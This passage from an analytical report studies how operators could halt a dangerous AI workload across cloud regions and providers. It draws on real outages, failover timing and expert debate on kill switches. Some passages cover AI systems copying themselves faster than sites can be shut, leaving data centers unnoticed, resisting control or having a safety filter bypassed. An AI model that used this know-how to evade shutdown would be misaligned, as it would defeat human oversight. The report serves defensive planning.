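4. The second Enactor deleted that old plan, which removed every IP address from the record.

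The empty record also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair. Engineers identified the problem after 50 minutes and restored the record by hand at 2:25 a.m. AWS had run three independent Enactors to make the service more resilient, and the fault could not have occurred with only one.

### Failed launches and healthy machines

AWS's virtual-machine service, EC2, needs DynamoDB to manage its physical servers. A management system holds a lease on each server and renews it every few minutes by checking the server's state. Without DynamoDB these checks failed, and leases expired over the next two and a half hours. EC2 does not put new virtual machines on a server without a lease, so customers' attempts to launch them failed. According to AWS, virtual machines already running "remained healthy" throughout.

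EC2 did not fully recover until 1:50 p.m., more than 11 hours after the DNS repair. So many servers needed new leases at once that the attempts timed out before the system could complete them, and AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Engineers limited incoming requests and restarted parts of the system, and by 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease. New machines could then start, but their network connections did not work because another system had a backlog of settings to distribute.

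The expired leases may also have blocked attempts to stop machines. AWS writes that a server without a lease needed a new one before its virtual machines could change state, and stopping is a change of state. A remote stop command could therefore have failed on the same servers that could not accept new work. AWS does not say how many stop commands failed, if any, but it mentions machines that terminated during the event, so some commands evidently worked, perhaps on servers whose leases were still valid.

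For a few hours after the leases were restored, conditions in the region would have suited a deliberate halt. From 7:04 a.m., software terminated some of the machines behind Lambda, AWS's service for running short programs, after failed health checks. Lambda could not replace them quickly because launches were still impaired.

The health checks failed because they were testing new machines whose network settings had not yet arrived. Load balancers alternately passed and failed the checks, and automatic failover between zones took working capacity out of service. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. Engineers restored the healthy capacity at 9:36 a.m. by disabling the automatic failover, which they re-enabled at 2:09 p.m. A provider can evidently suspend one kind of failover across a region during an emergency, but AWS took almost three hours to do so after detecting the problem.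 The change affected only failover between zones, so it presumably would not have prevented a customer's own DNS failover to another region.

### Sign-in and queries outside Virginia

Most of the damage stayed in Virginia. Customers who had copied their DynamoDB tables to other regions could still use those copies, although changes were slow to copy to and from Virginia.

Identity checks were less independent. Until 1:25 a.m., some customers got errors when they tried to sign in to AWS's management website for other regions, including those using the root credential, an account's most powerful login. A defect also made Redshift, AWS's database for analyzing large amounts of data, look up users' groups in Virginia, so for about an hour and a half, customers in every region who relied on AWS's identity system could not run queries. Customers whose user accounts were local to their Redshift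 cluster had no trouble.

AWS does not report that either fault stopped a machine outside Virginia. But an owner who wanted to halt a workload in Ireland that night might have been unable to sign in to the website to do so. The owner could not have opened a support case either. AWS's support center had moved to another region as planned, but a faulty subsystem then turned legitimate users away until 2:40 a.m.

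### A blank policy in every Google region

Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 reached every region directly. When a program sends a request to a Google service, a system called Service Control checks that the customer has permission and is within its quota. Each region has its own copy of Service Control and its own database of rules. Google replicated the rules between regions almost instantly, because quotas apply worldwide.

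Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), which reproduces Google's incident report, describes how a fault got through a staged release. On 29 May, Google added a quota check to Service Control and released the code region by region. The release caused no failures because the faulty code would run only when a certain kind of policy arrived. One arrived at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, with some fields blank. It spread to all regions within seconds, and every copy of Service Control that read it crashed, restarted, read it again and crashed again.

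The engineers who wrote the new check had included a "red button" to turn it off. They knew the cause within 10 minutes, had the button ready after about 25 and had applied it everywhere within 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In Iowa, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded their database, and full recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes.

Service Control itself halted completely. Automatic restarts could not bring it back, and failover to another region would not have helped because every region held the same policy. A workload whose copies all read the same replicated data can evidently fail everywhere at once, even if it runs in dozens of regions. An operator could use this to halt a workload deliberately by giving the program a setting that makes it exit every time it starts, provided that nobody else can change the setting back.

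For Google's customers, the outage was closer to a freeze. Google wrote in its first report, issued that night and copied in Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), that "existing streaming and IaaS resources were not impacted". Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) means rented machines, disks and networks. Converlens (2025), a Google Cloud customer, also reported that its application servers and databases kept running.

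Google's statement does not match every customer's experience. Confluent (2025), which sells data-streaming services, reported that reads and writes failed intermittently and that some of its processing jobs on Google Cloud stalled. The effect on a workload probably depends on how often it calls Google's services. A program can keep working on data in its own memory, but it needs permission each time it fetches a file from cloud storage.

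The outage also affected companies that were not Google customers. According to the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes, Cloudflare kept some of its authentication and configuration data on Google Cloud, so applications that relied on Cloudflare failed too. Google's service for running AI models was among the last to recover. Errors from some models lasted a little over six hours, and Google took more than an hour longer to restore normal capacity in Belgium and Singapore.

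### Other shared failures in 2025 and 2026

Similar accidents have hit other shared systems. The table gives approximate durations and the main effect of each outage on workloads.

| Outage | What failed | Duration | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Permission and quota checks in all regions | 3 hours, longer for some services | Freeze, with some running services also failing |
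| AWS, October 2025 | The DNS record of one database | 14.5 hours | Freeze in one region, sign-in errors in others |
| Azure Front Door, October 2025 | Settings of a worldwide delivery network | 8 hours | Users cut off |
| Azure Government, December 2025 | The key to a store of permissions | 3 hours | Freeze in all of its regions |
| Azure virtual machines, February 2026 | Access to set-up packages | 6.5 hours | Freeze in many regions, with stop commands affected |
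| Cloudflare, February 2026 | Route announcements for some customers | 6 hours | Users cut off |

The Azure Government outage is the clearest case of a single change blocking management of an entire cloud. Microsoft runs separate clouds for US government customers and for China. In each one, a gateway called Azure Resource Manager approves requests to create, change or delete resources, using permissions that Microsoft copies to all regions. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) recounts that on 8 December 2025 an automated system replaced the key the gateway needed to read those permissions. Management requests then failed in every Azure Government region. The same mistake had begun to affect customers of the Chinese cloud about seven hours earlier, and that outage lasted about nine hours. Microsoft had created the two clouds' keys on the same day, each with its own timer. Because the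 gateway handles deletions, both outages would have obstructed an operator trying to remove a workload by the usual route.

The February 2026 outage provides more direct evidence about stop commands. IsDown's *Outage in Microsoft Azure* (2026) copies a notice in which Microsoft listed "create, delete, update, scaling, start, stop" as virtual-machine operations that were returning errors. The cause was a security policy meant to block anonymous access to storage. Microsoft had begun to apply the policy one region at a time, but a defect spread it across many regions, where it blocked access to files that virtual machines need during set-up. When engineers restored access, the backlog of requests overloaded an identity service in one eastern US region. Automatic failover then redirected the retries to a western region and overloaded the service there too.

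Front Door and Cloudflare are networks that stand between users and other companies' servers, so their failures mostly cut workloads off from users. InfoQ (2025) reports that on 29 October 2025 a faulty setting in Front Door disrupted Microsoft 365, thousands of customers' sites and the website for managing Azure. The Stack adds that Azure's identity service was among at least 20 services affected. Microsoft then deliberately froze changes to Front Door. IsDown's *Outage in StatusCast* (2025) copies a notice that Front Door was stable again but that customers still could not create, update or delete anything on it.

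Cloudflare's worldwide outage on 18 November 2025 resembled Google's. According to Cloudflare (2025), a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file that its bot-detection system uses. The company sent the file to all its machines, where it exceeded a size limit and crashed the software (Cloudflare's chief executive, quoted in Willison, 2025).

In February 2026 Cloudflare also withdrew about 1,100 blocks of its customers' addresses. CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026) notes that some customers restored their service through Cloudflare's control panel before its engineers had finished. To cut off a workload this way, an operator would first have to lock the owner out of that panel.

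The outage of Microsoft 365, Microsoft's email and office software, on 12 and 13 November may have been the most widespread of 2026. It lasted about 24 hours and affected users in 74 countries and territories, according to CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026). CityNews attributes it to a hidden defect in Windows, a surge of traffic from a failover of the Teams chat service, and network gateways that were already offline. The outage is a poor model for a halt because nobody could easily reproduce these causes on purpose. It is more useful as an indication of the disruption caused by losing one widely shared service for a day.

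### How long a frozen workload lasts

A freeze leaves running machines alone, but many of them hold credentials that expire, and this can lead to a halt. The machines in an Amazon Redshift cluster, for example, use temporary credentials, and Redshift's automation replaces the machines if these expire without renewal. During the AWS outage, some credentials expired and the automation tried to obtain new machines, which EC2 could not supply. The affected clusters got stuck partway through the replacement and could not answer queries. AWS restored the last of them at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, more than 28 hours after the outage began.

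How quickly other workloads lose access depends on how long their credentials last. Suppose 1,000 copies of a program each hold an access token valid for one hour, and each copy renews its token just before it expires. If the renewals were spread evenly over the hour, half the copies would lose access within 30 minutes of the identity service failing, and all of them within an hour. With 12-hour tokens, the last copy would lose access after 12 hours. The certificates that prove a website's identity often last for weeks or months, so they would usually expire much later.

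Losing access does not necessarily stop a program. An AI model that has already loaded its weights can keep calculating without further permission. After its website's certificate expired, most browsers would warn users away, but the chips could continue processing any requests that still reached them. A training run would be disrupted more, because it needs permission to write its checkpoints to remote storage.

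Hardware failures also wear down a frozen workload. A very large synchronous training run has many failures a day and cannot continue once it has used up its spare machines. A chatbot with hundreds of independent copies could last much longer because it would lose them one by one.

Engineers also design systems to keep working without renewal. On 30 September 2026, an overload affected the control plane for Azure's network gateways in 33 regions. Some gateways that link customers' buildings to Azure restarted and could not fetch their settings. According to Microsoft, they stopped trying to fetch them after about 30 minutes, applied the last settings they had saved and reconnected. An operator waiting for a workload to stop could find that parts of it recovered on their own.

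An operator's permissions may expire before they finish halting a workload. Many companies give administrators powerful rights for only a few hours at a time. In December 2025, Microsoft's service for granting such rights malfunctioned for more than ten hours. Some customers' requests for new rights failed, but Microsoft notes that existing rights still expired on schedule. An operator whose rights expired partway through a halt could have been unable to renew them and finish.

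### Breaking a shared service on purpose

Shared services are attractive places to halt from because changes made there can spread quickly. Google's faulty policy reached every region in seconds, whereas AWS's staged releases take days. A fast freeze could prevent failover to any region where the workload would need new machines, but it might also block the commands for stopping copies that were already running. Before starting a freeze, it would be safer to have a working route for stop commands, or people at each site who can cut the power.

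The harm would fall mostly on people who have nothing to do with the workload. *Massive AWS Outage Affects Snapchat and Canva* (Curry, 2025) reports that the AWS outage took down Snapchat, Duolingo and the British tax authority's website, and kept Amazon's warehouses from signing off packages. BetaNews' *2025's biggest internet outages and what caused them* counts more than 17 million user reports. During the Microsoft 365 outage, British police forces could not receive online crime reports and pharmacists warned of delayed prescriptions. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) cites an estimate of $300 million to $500 million in insured losses, which excludes uninsured losses. A government might accept such harm for an hour to stop something very dangerous, but the AWS case suggests that an hour of deliberate damage could take most of a day to undo.

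Breaking a shared service also makes it harder to see whether the halt has worked. Google posted its first public notice about an hour after the crashes began, because the outage had also taken down its status page. Some customers' monitoring ran on Google Cloud and failed too. An operator relying on such monitoring could not easily tell whether a workload had stopped running or was just no longer reporting.

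Lifting the freeze is also risky. The Azure gateway outage of September 2026 began when a temporary ban on updates expired and many gateways resumed updating within a short time. The overload of Azure's identity service in February had a similar cause. An operator would have to let customers back in gradually while keeping out the dangerous workload's requests.

Using a shared service's normal controls would be much less destructive than breaking the service. An identity system can refuse one customer's credentials, and a quota system can set one customer's limit for new machines to zero. If the provider distributes that rule the way Google distributed its faulty policy, it takes effect in every region within seconds without affecting other customers. The provider would still have to stop the machines already running, and the owner might have other accounts that the rule did not cover.

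AI services may offer an even narrower target. Google Cloud (2026) reports that on 27 February 2026, a faulty change to the safety filter used for all Gemini models caused errors for almost two hours. The errors affected every Gemini model on Google's cloud platform, mainly in US regions and at its global address. If a company designs its models to refuse requests whenever such a filter is unavailable (known as failing closed), switching off the filter cuts users off from the models without affecting unrelated customers. The models would remain loaded and could restart work as soon as the filter returned. Someone with control of the machines could also bypass the filter.

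Providers treat shared weak points as defects and are trying to remove them. AWS switched off its faulty DNS automation worldwide pending a repair. Microsoft is building controls to prevent anyone from replacing a key that is still in use. Google promised to distribute replicated data in stages and to let Service Control fail open, so that requests go through when a check breaks. Even so, Uptime Institute's *Cloud availability improved in 2025* (2026) found that the worst outages became more severe that year, although overall availability improved. New weak points will probably keep appearing, but an operator cannot plan a halt around a defect that nobody has found yet.

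After Google's changes, crashing Service Control would no longer block launches, because requests would pass unchecked. A valid rule against one customer would still work while Service Control was running, but if Google released it in stages like other data, the customer could keep launching machines in regions the rule had not yet reached. To freeze a customer everywhere within seconds, Google would have to exempt such rules from the new delays, and a faulty rule could then once again reach every region at once.

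## Must every region be stopped at once?

A provider that can block one customer's launches everywhere within seconds can disable failover before it switches off any machines. If stopping one site is not enough, the operator has to stop the others too, but possibly not at the same moment. It doesn't follow that a halt requires such a block, or that all sites must then stop together.

### Three regions, 20 minutes apart

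Suppose a workload runs in region A, while standby regions B and C hold its programs and data but no running copy. If the active region goes down, software starts the workload in the next available region. This takes a time R, here five minutes. The operator shuts down A at minute 0, B at minute 20 and C at minute 40, and each region stays down.

The workload returns in B at minute 5 and runs there until minute 20. It returns in C at minute 25 and runs until minute 40, then ends because no open region is left. It has run for 30 of the 40 minutes since the first shutdown.

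If an operator shuts *n* regions at equal intervals of *g* minutes, the workload runs for (*n* − 1) × (*g* − R) minutes after the first shutdown, or zero if R is longer than *g*. With three regions, 20-minute intervals and an R of 5 minutes, that is 2 × (20 − 5) = 30 minutes. The 5-minute R is an assumption, and it is fast for a standby with nothing running. The table keeps the 20-minute intervals and changes only R.

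| Recovery time | What it might represent | Running time after minute 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | Copies already running in all three regions | 40 minutes |
| 5 minutes | A fast automated standby | 30 minutes |
| 8.5 minutes | A web shop with a pilot light, if software decides to fail over | 23 minutes |
| 23.5 minutes | The same shop, if a person decides | None |

The last row assumes that engineers prepare one region at a time. If they prepared B and C together, C would be ready after 23.5 minutes and could run until minute 40.

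Recovery time affects how long the workload runs in total, but the workload cannot run past minute 40, when the last machine it could use shuts down. It can end earlier if there is too little spare capacity. If C has no free machines, the workload ends at minute 20, when B shuts down.

The operator can also end the workload at minute 0 by shutting down all three regions before the first recovery finishes. Shutting down A at minute 0, B at minute 2 and C at minute 4 has the same effect as shutting them all down in the same second. "At once" therefore means within R of the first shutdown. Keeping each gap between shutdowns shorter than R is not enough. If the operator shuts down the regions at minutes 0, 4 and 8, and the software has been preparing B and C in parallel, the workload could run in C from minute 5 to minute 8.

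The five-minute window in the example may still be too short for a large provider. In Google Cloud's outage of June 2025, engineers took about 15 minutes to apply their "red button" everywhere once it was ready, going by the times in TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage*. Commands to switch off machines might spread faster than a change to a provider's software, but an operator would need to test this beforehand.

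An operator with more time could shut down the running copy last. If B and C shut down first, the workload cannot fail over, and it ends when A shuts down. With the same 20-minute intervals, it still ends at minute 40, after running for all 40 minutes instead of 30. But it never restarts, and its users lose the service only once. This order suits a planned halt better than an emergency.

### Freezing launches before the first shutdown

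Software built for resilience can react to a deliberate shutdown as it would to a fault. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) recommends running several equivalent AI components in parallel as a safety measure. In its example, a power grid has redundant AI controllers, and if a cyberattack or fault compromises the first, the second takes over instantly. The second would presumably also take over if an operator deliberately switched off the first, unless someone had disabled the failover.

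In the three-region example, the workload is running only in A, so the operator can end it at minute 0 by freezing new launches in B and C and then shutting down A. B and C can stay up while the freeze holds, and other customers there keep the machines they already have. For a workload of this kind, not every region has to stop, even eventually.

The freeze has to come before the shutdown, or very soon after it. Recovery takes five minutes, but the software might spend only the first 90 seconds detecting the failure and then request machines immediately. A freeze at minute 3 could therefore come after machines had already started in B. The freeze would still keep the workload from moving to C, so the workload would end when B shuts down at minute 20.

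The freeze also has to last until the operator has removed the stored instructions that would restart the workload, or has shut B and C as well. If it ends at minute 10 while the failover software is still trying to launch machines, the workload could be running in B by minute 15. The operator also needs a way to stop machines that does not depend on the frozen systems, because one fault can impair both launches and stop commands. In one incident, Google Cloud (2025) reported trouble creating machines in two regions and terminating them elsewhere.

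A freeze does not affect copies that are already running. If the workload is active in regions A, B and C, and the operator shuts them down at minutes 0, 20 and 40, the copy in C runs for the whole 40 minutes, with or without failover. Someone has to stop each copy, unless the remaining copies depend on something the earlier shutdowns removed, such as a database that needs a majority of regions.

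Turning off user redirection can still reduce the harm while the regions are being stopped. Suppose the three regions are stopped at minutes 0, 20 and 40, and each normally serves a third of the users but has room for half of all users. With redirection on, everyone has service until minute 20 and half of the users have it until minute 40. With redirection off, two thirds have service until minute 20 and one third until minute 40. Average service over the 40 minutes falls from 75% of normal to 50%. This reduces the harm if it depends on how many people use the workload, but makes little difference if one running copy can do the damage by itself.

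The table shows how these choices affect the example. Running time is counted from minute 0.

| Operator's action | Running time | When the workload ends |
|---|---|---|
| Shut A, B and C at minutes 0, 20 and 40 | 30 minutes | Minute 40 |
| Shut all three within five minutes | None | Minute 0 |
| Freeze launches in B and C, then shut A | None | Minute 0, if the freeze holds |
| Shut three regions with running copies at minutes 0, 20 and 40 | 40 minutes | Minute 40 |
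| Do the same after freezing launches | 40 minutes | Minute 40 |

Freezing first is therefore valuable for a workload with standby copies, especially when the operator can't shut every region within R. But it isn't always necessary, because the workload also ends if the operator shuts every region on a complete list and they all stay shut.

### When a sequence is not enough

Shutting down the regions one at a time assumes that the operator can tolerate some extra running time, keep each region shut down, and identify every place where the workload can run. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the operator may have to shut down all the regions at once.

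Half an hour would matter little for a training run that has already lasted weeks, but it could matter a great deal if an AI agent were attacking a hospital's computers. Stopping regions in sequence also takes longer when there are more of them. An operator working through 30 regions at 20-minute intervals would need 580 minutes, or almost ten hours. If R is five minutes, a workload with a standby in each region could run for 435 of those minutes. Ten teams with three regions each would finish in 40 minutes, which is much easier to arrange than shutting down all 30 regions within five minutes.

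Delays before the first shutdown may matter more than the intervals between shutdowns, and stopping every region at once would not shorten those delays. If OpenAI's responders used all of the 30 minutes they have to rule out a false alarm, and the shutdown sequence then took 40 minutes, the whole response would take 70. According to Axios, OpenAI is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which could remove most of the first 30 minutes. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. If the company is right about its own system, even a slow shutdown sequence would have finished in time.

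Regions that reopen cause a different problem. Suppose someone restores power to A at minute 30, while the workload is running in C. When C shuts at minute 40, the software restarts the workload in A by minute 45. The operator has now shut every region once, but the workload has never stopped for more than five minutes at a time.

Shutting regions A, B and C in sequence works only if A is still shut when C shuts. Suppose the operator can hold each region shut for only 30 minutes. With shutdowns at minutes 0, 20 and 40, the three regions are never all shut at once. If the operator shuts them simultaneously, nothing runs for 30 minutes. If the operator can hold each region shut for 60 minutes, the same sequence also works, and nothing runs from minute 40 to minute 60.

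Shutting down every region at once gives an operator with limited control over the sites time to delete the workload's records and revoke its credentials. If nobody does this, the workload may restart as soon as the power returns. Gruetzemacher (2026) makes the same point about much larger emergencies in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. He warns that lifting containment before removing the threat "resets the clock", and wants each measure against a hostile AI system to stay in force until people have verified that the threat is gone.

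If a workload can copy itself to new sites, shutting down regions one at a time may take longer than planned or never finish. Suppose copies are running in all three regions, and the operator finds every new site immediately and shuts one site every 20 minutes, starting at minute 0. If the workload reaches one new site every 35 minutes, the operator shuts the last copy at minute 60 instead of minute 40. If it reaches a new site every 15 minutes, the operator never catches up. Shutting all three regions at minute 0 would have left no copy to spread. In NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*, Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, concludes that people would have to "simultaneously interrupt" every copy of a self-copying program, device by device.

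Gruetzemacher proposes international arrangements for simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, but mainly for accidents, such as AI systems that interact too fast for people to supervise. Against a system that actively resists control, Gruetzemacher recommends escalating in steps, from isolating particular systems to disrupting networks and finally shutting down infrastructure. On timing alone, a simultaneous shutdown seems better suited to a resisting system than to an accident, because a resisting system could benefit most from the time between steps. Gruetzemacher recommends escalation because wide shutdowns can do enormous harm, so each step needs approval from a higher level of authority. Preparing and approving a simultaneous shutdown of known sites in advance would reduce this conflict between speed and caution, though it would not make a false alarm any less harmful.

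### Two views of how hard a shutdown is

Many commentators argue that redundancy defeats a switch at a single site. A-Team Insight says that an application that loses a British data center may "degrade rather than stop". The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026) reports that most experts consider AI kill switches impractical, and it cites data centers' backup systems, which save workloads in an outage, as one reason. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jason Rebholz, a co-founder of Evoke Security, calls a universal switch "near impossible to implement today". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is more cautious, listing the distributed nature of AI systems among several difficulties that researchers need to work on.

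Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, are more optimistic about AI systems contained to data centers. They write that shutting these down is "relatively technically straightforward", but they are unsure whether a shutdown is technically feasible at all if a system has spread widely to personal computers. Mondaq's legal commentary *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* holds that shutting a data center will be effective because third-party data centers currently host nearly all AI systems. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, says in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that a switch for a single building "could be trivially easy".

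Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about who gives the order. A-Team Insight discusses an order from one government to one country's data centers, while the application's other regions are abroad and can keep running. In the three-region example, only A shuts down, and the workload resumes in B at minute 5 and stays there. Barnett and colleagues consider a halt coordinated between governments, in which every data center on the list eventually shuts down. A-Team Insight's objection is correct for the single-country order, but it doesn't show that a coordinated shutdown would fail or would have to happen everywhere at once.

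The two sides also differ on what has to stop. Rebholz means a switch for the whole ecosystem of AI models and agents. Thierry Poibeau of the French research center CNRS similarly says, in the AFP story that NDTV published, that nobody controls AI as a whole. Barnett and colleagues' remark concerns particular dangerous systems on hardware that the authorities can find. Stopping one company's model in three regions does not require the ability to stop every AI program in the world. According to NDTV, Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, considers an emergency shutdown "theoretically and practically possible" for a centralized system under its operator's control, but much harder where AI programs have permission to act on other software and machines.

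Someone who controls the service may be able to cut users off without switching off any region. Mondaq reports that the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Mythos and Fable. Anthropic could not separate those users from others, so it disabled access for everyone. This is good evidence that a cooperative owner can withdraw a model from users everywhere, but not that the owner can stop every running copy. It is also weak evidence about uncooperative owners.

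Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, help explain the disagreement by showing that the simple case for an off switch assumes people can identify the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt those components without creating a greater hazard. They accept that these conditions can hold and that distribution does not make a system "inherently uncontrollable". They add that redundancy can help when independent backups keep essential services going while a dangerous system is off, but that extra copies of the dangerous system make it harder to stop.

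Even people who agree that data centers are easy to switch off may doubt that anyone will act in time. *Can we just pull the plug?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agrees that the most powerful models run in corporate data centers. But it argues that companies are reluctant to switch off a source of revenue, and that a sufficiently capable system could leave its data center before anyone noticed a problem. Yudkowsky and Soares are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett and colleagues also work. Their prediction about future systems is compatible with Barnett and colleagues' claim, which applies only while the system remains in data centers. If the system has already left, shutting down every listed site at the same time achieves little.

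Both sides agree that the operator needs to know where the system is running. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point argues in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that AI is already on phones and laptops, and that "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down." Barnett and colleagues write that authorities must know where AI hardware is before they can shut it down. They see no technical obstacle to tracking chip shipments or inspecting data centers. They expect concentrating AI chips in a few registered data centers to take significant effort, and they say there are no working prototypes yet of the technology for chips that report their own location. The shutdown they call straightforward therefore depends on governments compiling a list of sites before the emergency.

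## Workloads spread over several providers and private data centers

A list of one provider's sites can miss part of a workload, because the owner may also rent machines from a second provider or keep some in its own building. Engineers call using two or more cloud providers multi-cloud, and they call combining a public cloud with a private data center hybrid. Both terms describe a company rather than a workload. Under the definition from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which finished an investigation of cloud services in July 2025, a company that keeps its email at one provider and its website at another is multi-cloud, although each provider could still stop the workload it hosts.

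### Four arrangements that people confuse

Suppose a travel company runs a booking chatbot at provider A, and A decides to stop it. Whether the chatbot goes offline depends on what the company has at other providers or in its own data centers.

| What the company has | When A stops the chatbot | Can A keep it stopped? |
|---|---|---|
| Email at provider B, the chatbot only at A | The chatbot stops and the email carries on | Yes, unless the company rebuilds the chatbot elsewhere |
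| A portable chatbot that could run at B but has no copy there | It stops until the company starts it at B | No |
| The chatbot running at A and B | The copy at B keeps serving users | No, and A cannot stop all of it |
| The chatbot at A, with a standby in a private data center | It stops until the standby takes over | No |

A can stop the portable chatbot and the one with a private standby, but it can't keep either from restarting elsewhere. It can't stop the chatbot that already runs at both providers. The private standby is harder to block than the portable chatbot because it can start without a cloud provider's permission. If A and B both froze the company's launches, the portable chatbot would stay down, but the one with a private standby could return.

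If the chatbot depends on A's own database and tools, the company has to rebuild much of it before another provider can run it. According to the CMA's *Summary of final decision* (2025), fewer than 1% of customers switch provider each year. Switching is harder because providers' services differ and customers pay egress fees to move their data out. But some customers are content where they are, so the low rate is weak evidence of how long a determined owner would need to move.

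Splitting one workload between providers can make it easier to stop. If a company stores its data with one provider and analyzes it with another, either provider can halt the analysis. The CMA notes that this kind of integration creates several points of failure.

Work can also move between providers because of price. For the CMA's *Cloud Services Market Investigation Qualitative Customer Research Final Report* (2024), the research firm Jigsaw interviewed 60 people at 50 businesses. Some of the businesses ran jobs such as machine learning in a private data center and, when it was full, automatically sent the rest to whichever cloud had spare machines at a good price. If one provider refused such a job, the software would presumably try the next.

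### What has to exist twice

A workload can survive the loss of a provider only if everything it needs also exists somewhere else. The owner has to keep the workload's data current in both places and pay egress fees on whatever leaves the first provider. This is a small burden for a finished AI model but a large one for a database that changes all day.

Different providers may also use different accelerators. TechInformed reports that Anthropic uses more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and serve its Claude models. In Microsoft's cloud, Claude runs on NVIDIA chips, according to a customer quoted in Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. Engineers have to adapt and test the software for each type of chip, and the workload's owner has to secure enough chips of each type.

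An independent copy also needs its own identity system to approve sign-ins, its own DNS service to direct users and its own tools to install and start programs. Many owners use one set for all their copies because it is simpler to run. Some customers told the CMA that they had linked their identity systems across clouds for this reason, and a common combination in Jigsaw's interviews was Microsoft's identity system with another provider's machines.

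Sharing a component across providers makes a workload less resilient. Suppose a workload has a copy on each of two providers, which each fail 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year, and their failures are unrelated. Both providers are down at once 0.0001% of the time, or about 32 seconds a year. If both copies need the same identity system to serve users, and it also fails 0.1% of the time, users lose service for about nine hours a year.

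The same shared part gives an operator one place from which to act on both copies.

| Shared part | What an operator could do there | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| DNS provider | Delete the workload's name | Most users lose access, but both copies keep running |
| Identity system | Refuse the workload's credentials | Both copies lose access to data as their credentials expire, but may keep running |
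| Database at one provider | Switch it off | Programs at both providers stall if they have to write to it |
| Deployment tool | Set the number of copies to zero | The workload stops at both providers |

Even a private data center may depend on outside services. In TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot gives the example of a European company that moves its AI workloads to Frankfurt. Its application may still call a model in another country and rely on identity and monitoring services abroad. Whoever runs that model could disable the application without needing access to the machines in Frankfurt.

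### How common active use of several providers is

The best figures come from customer records that the CMA obtained from AWS, Microsoft and Google. According to the CMA's *Appendix I*, its analysts matched customers' names across the three sets, leaving out those who spent less than $1,000 a year with a provider. In 2023, 7.5% of customers used at least two of the three clouds, and they accounted for 40.8% of all spending. Around 2% of customers who spent less than $10,000 used at least two, compared with 50–60% of those who spent more than $20 million.

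These percentages count companies with accounts at two providers, whether or not the accounts are related. A typical two-cloud customer spent 80% of its budget on one provider and 20% on the other. If that split held for all multi-cloud spending, second clouds would receive about 8% of the total (40.8% × 20%). Much of that presumably pays for separate workloads, so spending on second copies of the same workload is probably well below 8%. An owner with an 80/20 split who tried to move everything to the second cloud would need about five times the capacity it normally uses there.

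Jigsaw found that none of the 50 businesses it studied simply duplicated its systems on two public clouds, though some had plans for moving to another provider after a failure. If the businesses were a random sample, this result would still be compatible with a true share of up to about 6%. One interviewee at an online retailer considered duplication pointless because an outage hits everyone, "so you can always 'blame' Google".

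Surveys give much higher figures. The CMA's *Appendix C* reviews several that cloud providers had cited:

| Survey | Respondents | Share using several providers or clouds |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | 1,004 | 61% |
| Public First, a research firm | 1,001 | 71% |
| Flexera, a software vendor | 750 | 87% |

All three surveys used commercial online panels, whose members may differ from cloud customers in general. Flexera's figure also includes companies that combine one public cloud with a private one. Respondents may also have misunderstood the questions. In Ofcom's survey, 18% said they had switched provider, but when Ofcom's researchers conducted 64 longer interviews, they found no one who had left AWS, Microsoft or Google. They concluded that the survey had counted companies moving from their own machines into the cloud as switchers.

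The customer records are more reliable, but they end in 2023. Amazon and Microsoft have since agreed to act on egress fees and make their services work together more easily for UK customers, according to the law firm Steptoe. This may make running at two providers more common.

### Which AI models run on which clouds

Developers of the most capable AI models now commonly offer them through several clouds. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) still described its cloud, Azure, as the exclusive provider of OpenAI's stateless APIs, which process each request independently. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that it could serve all its products on any cloud. The next day, AWS offered OpenAI's models in a limited preview on Bedrock, its service for running AI models, according to The Decoder.

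By August, Bedrock customers could use the GPT-5.6 models and have their requests spread automatically over several regions, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands API support and introduces Cross Region Inferencing* (2026). Halting one of these models therefore involves two providers, at least one of which has internal redundancy.

AWS, Microsoft and Google all sell access to Anthropic's Claude models. A single cloud may offer two routes to the same model, run by different companies. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* explains that customers of that platform sign in and pay through AWS, but Anthropic operates the service and processes the data outside AWS's boundary. On Bedrock, the other AWS route, AWS processes the data. Microsoft's Foundry also offers Claude in two ways, hosted on Azure or by Anthropic, and Anthropic operates the model in both.

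The companies have announced who operates or sells these services, but not who may switch them off. The last column is therefore an inference.

| Route | Who runs the model | Who could probably close the route |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own service | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic, or AWS by refusing sign-ins |
| Claude on Bedrock | AWS | AWS, perhaps at Anthropic's request |
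| Claude in Foundry, on Azure | Anthropic, on Microsoft's cloud | Either company |
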